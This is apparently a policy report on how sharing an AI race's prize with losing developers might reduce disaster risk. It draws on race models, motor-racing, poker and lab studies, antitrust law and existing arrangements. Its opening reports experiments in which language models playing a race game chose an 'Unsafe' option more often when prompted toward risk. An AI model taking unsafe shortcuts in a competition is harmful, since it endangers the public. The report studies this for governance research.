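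The results are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. A lab's decision to cut safety work depends on its managers, investors and staff. The models' moves in this game depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. When the researchers raised the company executive's described willingness to take risks from the lowest of six levels to the highest, the use of Unsafe rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time.

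They also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of moves, so its risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. The trials were small, and adding companies also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions, so the results are poor evidence against the models in which more competitors increase the danger.

The loser again got none of the prize, so these trials don't test a pledge either.

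### Prize gaps and crashes in motor racing

Sport offers more direct evidence, because organisers vary the gap between prizes. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 of the 29 races held in 1990 by NASCAR, the American stock car racing organisation. They defined the prize gap as the average prize for the top twenty drivers minus the average for everyone below them. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, which drivers must complete at reduced speed, without overtaking, while crews clear the track.

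Across all 28 races, the prize gap had virtually no relationship to the number of caution laps, which averaged roughly 40. But the relationship differed above and below a gap of about $14,200, one standard deviation more than the average. Above that level, each extra $1,000 went with about 4.5 more caution laps. Below it, each extra $1,000 went with about 5.5 fewer, so drivers seemed to become more careful as the gap widened.

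The second result conflicts with the claim that a larger gap always leads to more risk. If it held for AI developers, narrowing an extreme gap would make them safer, but narrowing an ordinary one might make them less safe. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the rise in caution laps at high gaps depends on at most three races. All the others had gaps of between $8,000 and $13,000. Becker and Huselid had also left out the Daytona race, which had by far the largest purse, and both results were considerably weaker when they included it. They ask readers to interpret the safety results "very cautiously".

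O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, examined a later change in the sport called the Chase. The top ten drivers compete for the championship over the season's final races, while lower-ranked drivers race alongside them. O'Roark and colleagues found more accidents in these races, which is consistent with higher stakes encouraging risk-taking. The extra accidents occurred among title contenders and other drivers alike, whatever their position, although tournament theory, the study of contests that reward people by rank, predicts that they should depend on how far each driver is from the leader. One explanation could be that a driver who takes a risk often crashes into someone who hasn't. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of what losers receive, because it compares the final races with earlier ones rather than comparing different prizes for losing.

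A crash in motor racing harms some rivals, and the caution period that follows slows everyone down. But the race then restarts, somebody still collects the full prize, and drivers who avoid the crash may gain places. Most drivers therefore have much less stake in the leader's safety than a losing AI team that expects a share of the prize.

### What tournament theory adds

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, the economist Hvide (2002) modelled contestants who compete for rank and choose both how hard to work and how widely their results can vary. He found that ordinary prizes for the best result lead to excessive risk and little effort. When luck largely decides the winner, extra work hardly affects the odds, so equally able rivals can all work less without falling behind. Giving the top prize to the most moderate result rather than the best can restore low risk and high effort.

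Hvide's remedy changes how the winner is chosen but leaves the loser's prize the same. Sharing the prize would do less in this kind of model. If contestants lose nothing by taking extra risk, any remaining gap between first and second prize still gives them a reason to prefer a contest decided by luck. (This is this report's own inference from the model's logic.) Sharing works better in the 2013 race model because contestants there do lose something by taking extra risk.

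There may be a trade-off between caution and effort. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) also let contestants choose how much luck affects their results, and found that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort. An employer might therefore prefer to pay losers nothing. In an AI race, part of the effort goes into speed, so a pledge that reduced effort could improve safety but delay the technology for people waiting for it.

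In both models, risk means variation in contestants' results, not a disaster that everyone shares. A contestant whose gamble fails loses its own chance of the prize and improves everyone else's.

### Laboratory contests, finance and poker

Laboratory experiments give mixed results. Domingos and Han, summarising earlier work, report that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the prize. The case for sharing relies on the second finding. However, Domingos and Han add that the effect of competition depends on the rules, who is ahead and earlier wins and losses. In Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson's *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, 115 people played a card game that measures risk-taking, some in competition and some not. Competition increased their physical arousal but overall didn't change how much risk they took.

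In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) varied the number of players (two or eight) and whether the best performance always won or a better performance only improved the odds of winning. Players were particularly likely to take more risk when there were eight of them and the best performance always won. This fits the race models, in which extra rivals and a decisive lead both tend to add danger. The experiment doesn't show whether paying the losers would have made players more careful. It also differs from the race models because a failed gamble makes winning easier for everyone else.

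Outside the laboratory, Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) point to investment funds that take excessive risks to appear on year-end lists of top performers, and to sports clubs that almost go bankrupt trying to win. These examples show that competition for rank can accompany serious risk-taking, but not how much of it a smaller prize gap would prevent. If a fund's bets fail, its clients bear much of the loss. The harm extends beyond the risk-taker, as it would in an AI disaster, but rival funds can still prosper.

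The clearest evidence that experienced competitors respond to prizes comes from poker. *Prize and Risk-Taking Strategy in Tournaments* (Lee, 2004) used the televised World Poker Tour as a natural experiment and found that professional players adjusted their risks to the prize structure. They were also more sensitive to losses than to gains. If AI developers were similar, a promised share of the gains might make them more careful than the models predict, because a disaster would take away money they had begun to count on.

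Poker professionals know the prizes and can estimate their odds much better than a lab can estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe. They also have no reason to fear a rival's recklessness as a losing lab might, because when one player bets everything and loses, the others stay in the tournament and move closer to the top prizes.

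## What should a sharing pledge contain if it is to make a race safer?

None of the experiments on AI races paid the loser a share of the prize, so anyone drafting a pledge has to base its terms mainly on models. In several models built in different ways, the share has to be large to make the race safer. Other terms rest on a single model or an untested calculation.

| Term of the pledge | Choice with the most support | Strength of the support |
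|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly half the prize in a race between two teams | Strong: the race, timing and evolutionary models agree, though teams with modest wants would need less |
| Recipients | Close rivals, or causes that all the teams value | Moderate: it depends on how much the teams value money and the causes |
| Signatories | Every team close to the lead | Moderate: it follows from the 2013 model when teams know each other's capabilities |
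| Trigger | A safe win in a close race, measured by company value | Weak: one example and some practical arguments |
| Coverage | Access to the AI and limits on the winner's power, as well as money | Moderate for states, weaker for companies |
| Condition on losers | A passed safety audit | Weak: only the original example below |

### Who gets paid

With several rivals, paying them all equally can waste much of the money. Suppose three teams know each other's capabilities and care only about their own part of the prize. The leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and 0.5 ahead of the third. Without a pledge, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2, because the second team would overtake a more careful leader.

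If the winner promises 40 per cent of the prize to the runner-up alone, the second team gains by overtaking only if the leader's safety level is above 0.6. The third team, which expects nothing, would overtake at anything above 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.5. If the two losers split the same 40 per cent, the second team has much more reason to overtake, and the leader can go no higher than 0.3. (Calculations in this section are original and use the 2013 model unless a source is named.) The teams that most need to sign are therefore those close enough to tempt the leader into cutting safety, and the runner-up should get most of the shared prize. However, teams may then cut corners to come second, which matters if a losing team's system can also cause harm.

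A pledge can share gains with both rivals and the public. In the dangerous race from earlier tables, with two teams, no information, a capability range of 0.5 and an initial enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 75 per cent without a pledge. Giving the loser about 43 per cent of the gains removes that risk. So does giving 30 per cent each to the loser and the public, even if the teams place no value on the public's share, because the loser again gets three quarters of what the winner keeps.

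The teams would prefer the first version, which leaves each with an expected 50 per cent of the prize instead of 35. But both are far better than the 12.5 per cent each expects without a pledge. The mixed version might suit a government that wanted wider distribution as well as safety, provided that safety work costs little enough that the teams would still do it for a smaller reward.

### The Windfall Clause's rising percentages

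O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a schedule that works like a progressive income tax. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output and 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output. The rate rises to 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent of output, and to 50 per cent on anything above that.

Each rate applies only to the profits in its own band, so a firm gives away a much smaller share of its total profits than its top rate. The hypothetical firm that earns $5 trillion, in a world economy of $268 trillion, has a top rate of 20 per cent. It owes about $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third, which together make up just under 10 per cent of its profits.

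A racing team cares about the fraction of the whole prize it would give up. The next table applies the schedule to the same dangerous race, treating the firm's profits as the whole prize and setting donation enmity at 0.4.

| Profits as a percentage of world output | Top rate | Fraction of all profits pledged | Risk if the money goes to good causes | Risk if it goes to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
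| 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.9% (the $5 trillion firm) | 20% | 10% | 73% | 72% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 72% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 34% | 67% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 47% | 62% | 0 |

Under the schedule, even a firm whose profits equalled world output would donate less than half of them, and the race would still carry a 62 per cent risk. At more plausible profits, the schedule hardly changes the gap between winning and losing.

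O'Keefe and colleagues had good reasons for the low rates. They wanted small payments near the threshold to show that a firm meant to keep its promise and to test whether the Clause worked. They also wanted signatories always to gain from earning more and to stay competitive with firms that hadn't signed. A pledge meant to slow a race could keep the first threshold and the incentive to earn more, but charge a flat 46 per cent on profits above 0.1 per cent of output. The $5 trillion firm would then give up about 44 per cent of its profits. The risk in this race would be zero if the loser received the money, but still 63 per cent if it went to good causes.

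The schedule also ties payments to the size of the world economy. If AI doubled world output while the firm's profits stayed at $5 trillion, the firm would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. That makes sense for a clause about unusual concentrations of wealth, but it makes the promised share harder for a rival to count on when deciding how much risk to take.

### What triggers payment, and what it covers

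A pledge triggered by profit is poorly suited to a race, because a developer that puts all its revenue into computing power could be far ahead with no profit to share. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that firms might use strategic accounting or contractual loopholes to avoid paying. A pledge of shares in the company would give recipients part of its value even while it reported losses. The pledge would have to specify a fraction of all the shares that exist when payment falls due. If it promised a fixed 40 shares out of 100 and the company later issued another 100, the promised portion would fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

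Payment could also depend on how close the race was. In Bova and colleagues' main example, the risk was still only about 3 per cent when clear leaders could cancel a full pledge. A pledge could build in this condition from the start by requiring payment only if independent testers found the runner-up within an agreed distance of the leader. The condition would keep weak teams from entering just to collect a loser's share. It works less well if teams can't measure the lead until after they have decided how careful to be.

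A pledge to share only money doesn't address the other reasons a team would not want to lose. Suppose 60 per cent of the prize's value to a team is money and 40 per cent is power, such as control over who may use the AI. If the winner hands over 40 per cent of the money and keeps all the power, the loser gets 24 per cent of the total value and the winner keeps 76 per cent. Enmity is then 0.68, and the risk in the dangerous race is 63 per cent. If the winner could also share 40 per cent of the power, the risk would be 25 per cent.

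Companies trade access to AI. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article, Microsoft has a stake of roughly 27 per cent in OpenAI and rights to its intellectual property through 2032. Members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium that scans critical infrastructure for security flaws, get exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. A pledge could promise a loser similar rights after a safe win. Granting them during the race would be riskier, since it could help a moderately hostile rival catch up.

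### A share for losers who pass a safety audit

If the loser's share is unconditional, it goes to careful and reckless losers alike. Making it depend on the loser's safety work would give each team a reason to do that work even when it expects to lose.

The following example, which is original to this report, slightly changes the two-lab race from the opening section. The prize is still 100, and a lab that skips its tests still has a one-in-five chance of disaster if it wins. But a lab that skips its tests while its rival runs them now has only a three-in-four chance of winning, and the tests cost 5. The table shows Lab A's expected gain.

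| What the labs do | Winner keeps everything | Loser always receives 40 | Loser receives 40 only if it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| A skips, B tests | 60 | 46 | 36 |
| A tests, B skips | 20 | 34 | 44 |
| Both skip | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With an unconditional share, A gets 46 by skipping while B tests, compared with 45 if both test. A skipper loses one race in four and receives a payment of 40 when it does, which contributes 10 of the 46. The condition removes this payment, so A gets only 36 by skipping.

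A conditional share also helps a careful lab whose rival skips testing. If the careful lab wins, it owes nothing and keeps all 100, and if it loses, it still collects 40. Testing is now worth 44 against a rival that skips, compared with 40 for skipping too. So each lab should test whatever it expects the other to do, and no longer has to trust its rival. For both labs to test in equilibrium, an unconditional share has to be at least 43, but a conditional share only has to be 25. At a conditional share of 34, testing is the better choice whether or not the rival tests.

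Making the share conditional addresses much of the problem of costly safety work. With an unconditional share of 40, both labs testing is an equilibrium only if the tests cost 4 or less. With the condition, it remains an equilibrium up to a cost of 14, but at any cost above 9, both labs skipping the tests is also an equilibrium.

The condition also changes how weak entrants behave. Suppose A and B both test, and a third lab, C, can't win if it tests but has a one-in-ten chance if it skips. The two losers split the 40. If C gets its share whether or not it tests, it expects about 23 from skipping and 15 from testing. If C has to test to qualify, it expects only about 5 from skipping, so it tests.

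But C still takes half of the loser's share. If the other labs tested, A and B would now each expect 35 from testing and 36 from skipping it, so the pledge would narrowly fail to make testing the better choice. A safety condition must be combined with either a closed list of recipients or a rule that pays most of the share to the runner-up.

The pledge works only if the auditor is accurate and independent of the winner. Both labs skipping their tests would be an equilibrium again if the auditor mistakenly passed more than 40 per cent of labs that had skipped them, or mistakenly failed more than one careful lab in six. The auditor must be independent because a winner saves 40 whenever the loser fails the audit.

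Sending a disqualified lab's share to the public would remove that conflict of interest, and testing would still be each lab's better choice. This works only if the labs value the public's gain at no more than about 45 per cent of a gain of their own. If they valued it more, both labs could skip their tests and take satisfaction in the donation.

Independent evaluators might provide the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuous access to their systems and training, similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its rivals, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The audits promised under the White House Accord could also provide this evidence if auditors applied a common standard.

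### Payments between competitors under US and EU law

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes how US courts treat agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on such agreements, prohibits restraints of trade. Courts usually condemn price fixing, market division and limits on output without examining their effects in each case. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

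A U.S. antitrust precedent counts against profit sharing. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the only two daily newspapers in Tucson had agreed to set prices jointly and pool all their profits. According to the Supreme Court's official summary, the violation was plain, partly because pooling profits by an inflexible ratio "reduces incentives to compete". A sharing pledge is also meant to make rivals care less about beating each other, and a court might doubt that the only effect would be fewer shortcuts on safety.

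A later case was more favourable. Four supermarket chains in Southern California expected a strike and agreed to compensate any chain that lost a disproportionate amount of sales, which led to payments of more than $140 million. According to Economists Incorporated's *Court Rules that Limited Profit-Pooling Agreements...*, a federal appeals court found that this limited pool was neither automatically illegal nor suitable for an abbreviated review. It would still need a full rule-of-reason inquiry, which the firms could lose. A pledge to split nearly half of an enormous prize looks closer to the Tucson arrangement than to a pool formed for a strike.

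Felstead's analysis of agreements to pause AI development suggests how the form of a pledge might affect its legality. A lab that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it runs little antitrust risk. A contract between labs to pause carries considerable risk, and using a common auditor whose findings oblige every lab to pause carries a risk in between. Labs that pause because a law requires it don't violate antitrust law.

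By the same reasoning, a company that independently promises to fund good causes should be fairly safe legally. But in Bova and colleagues' design, each firm's promise takes effect only if its rivals sign too. This condition protects firms from free-riders, but it adds legal risk because it makes the pledge look much more like an agreement between competitors. A law requiring every developer to share would avoid this conflict.

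Without such a law, rivals could attach the pledge to joint safety testing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses, rather than triple that amount, for firms that notify the authorities. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests but not a pause. He doesn't discuss profit sharing, but a payment for passing jointly designed tests would at least be more clearly connected to research than a simple split of the prize.

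Official guidance used to help with this kind of question. Under guidelines issued in 2000, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary for a productive collaboration. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and the FTC now says this left industry without guidance. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), but had not issued one by July.

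Even a new version of the guidelines might not help the largest labs. The old version offered a safe zone to collaborators with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, and Felstead doubts this would be useful to companies at the frontier.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one. Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

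Labs can still ask the Justice Department about their plans. Stanley Woodward, who was then running its antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department also issues business review letters, which tell companies how it is likely to respond to a specific plan. In a 2014 statement, the government supported exchanging technical information about cyber threats, but that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and sharing profits would go further than either.

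Even a favourable letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. They cite rival executives' public endorsements of the essay, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but if public remarks can bring a lawsuit within a week, a signed profit-sharing contract would surely bring one too.

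European law also allows for joint research. Felstead quotes a 2023 regulation in which the European Commission expects such cooperation to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. A payment to whoever loses a race doesn't obviously fit that description. The EU's top competition official has also argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An enforcer with that view would probably be hard to persuade that rivals should have less reason to compete.

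### What existing arrangements would pay a loser

| Arrangement | If the company named wins | If a rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "assist clause" | Not applicable | OpenAI stops competing and helps a suitable rival, with no promised share in return |
| OpenAI's former profit cap | Profits above the cap go to OpenAI's nonprofit | The rival owes nothing |
| OpenAI Foundation's present stake | The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the winner | It owns 26 per cent of a losing company |
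| Anthropic's planned public benefit fund | The fund owns 5 per cent of the winner | It owns 5 per cent of a losing company |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of the winner | The stake gives OpenAI nothing |

The assist clause in OpenAI's Charter is the only one of these that would directly remove a competitor. OpenAI commits to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. In the 2013 model with no information, a capability range of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 83 to 75 per cent, and going from two to one ends the race.

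Like an audited share, the clause also makes help conditional on the rival's safety, but it rewards the leader rather than the loser. Felstead objects that the Charter doesn't define which projects qualify or when they are close enough. A rival can't safely slow down if it is relying on such a vague promise. Felstead adds that carrying out the clause might break antitrust law, because the competitor would have to agree to OpenAI's help.

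The OpenAI Foundation's stake works as a donation by one firm. If a rival would otherwise get nothing from OpenAI's win and has a donation enmity of 0.4, the stake makes that win worth about 16 per cent of the prize to the rival. OpenAI gets no such benefit if the rival wins. OpenAI's old profit cap had the same limitation.

Ownership stakes in rivals come closer to a true loser's share. Amazon, which develops its own AI models, owns part of Anthropic, and *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that this stake added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic won the race, Amazon would share in the gains without any new pledge.

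However, these stakes are one-way. If one of the two teams in the dangerous race owned 27 per cent of the other, the risk would fall from 75 to about 70 per cent. The owner would become more careful, but the other team would still get nothing if it lost. If each owned 27 per cent of the other, the risk would be about 60 per cent. An outside investor with equal stakes in both labs wouldn't care which won, but that makes the race safer only if the investor can influence how much safety work the labs do.

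None of these arrangements promises anything to a state that loses. O'Keefe and colleagues think the Windfall Clause has an advantage over most taxes here, because money pledged under a private contract can be spent across borders. They suggest that this could reduce hostile competition between countries for the benefits of AI. Amodei has also called for global coordination that would include non-democratic governments, with verified compliance and international inspections. Those inspections could in principle provide the audit that a conditional sharing agreement between states would need.

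A government would need to know its share before deciding how hard to race. The Windfall Clause leaves the choice of projects to distributors, who would weigh effectiveness, accountability, public legitimacy and the developers' own interests. Under that rule, a country that came second might receive a great deal or very little, and it could not know which during the race.
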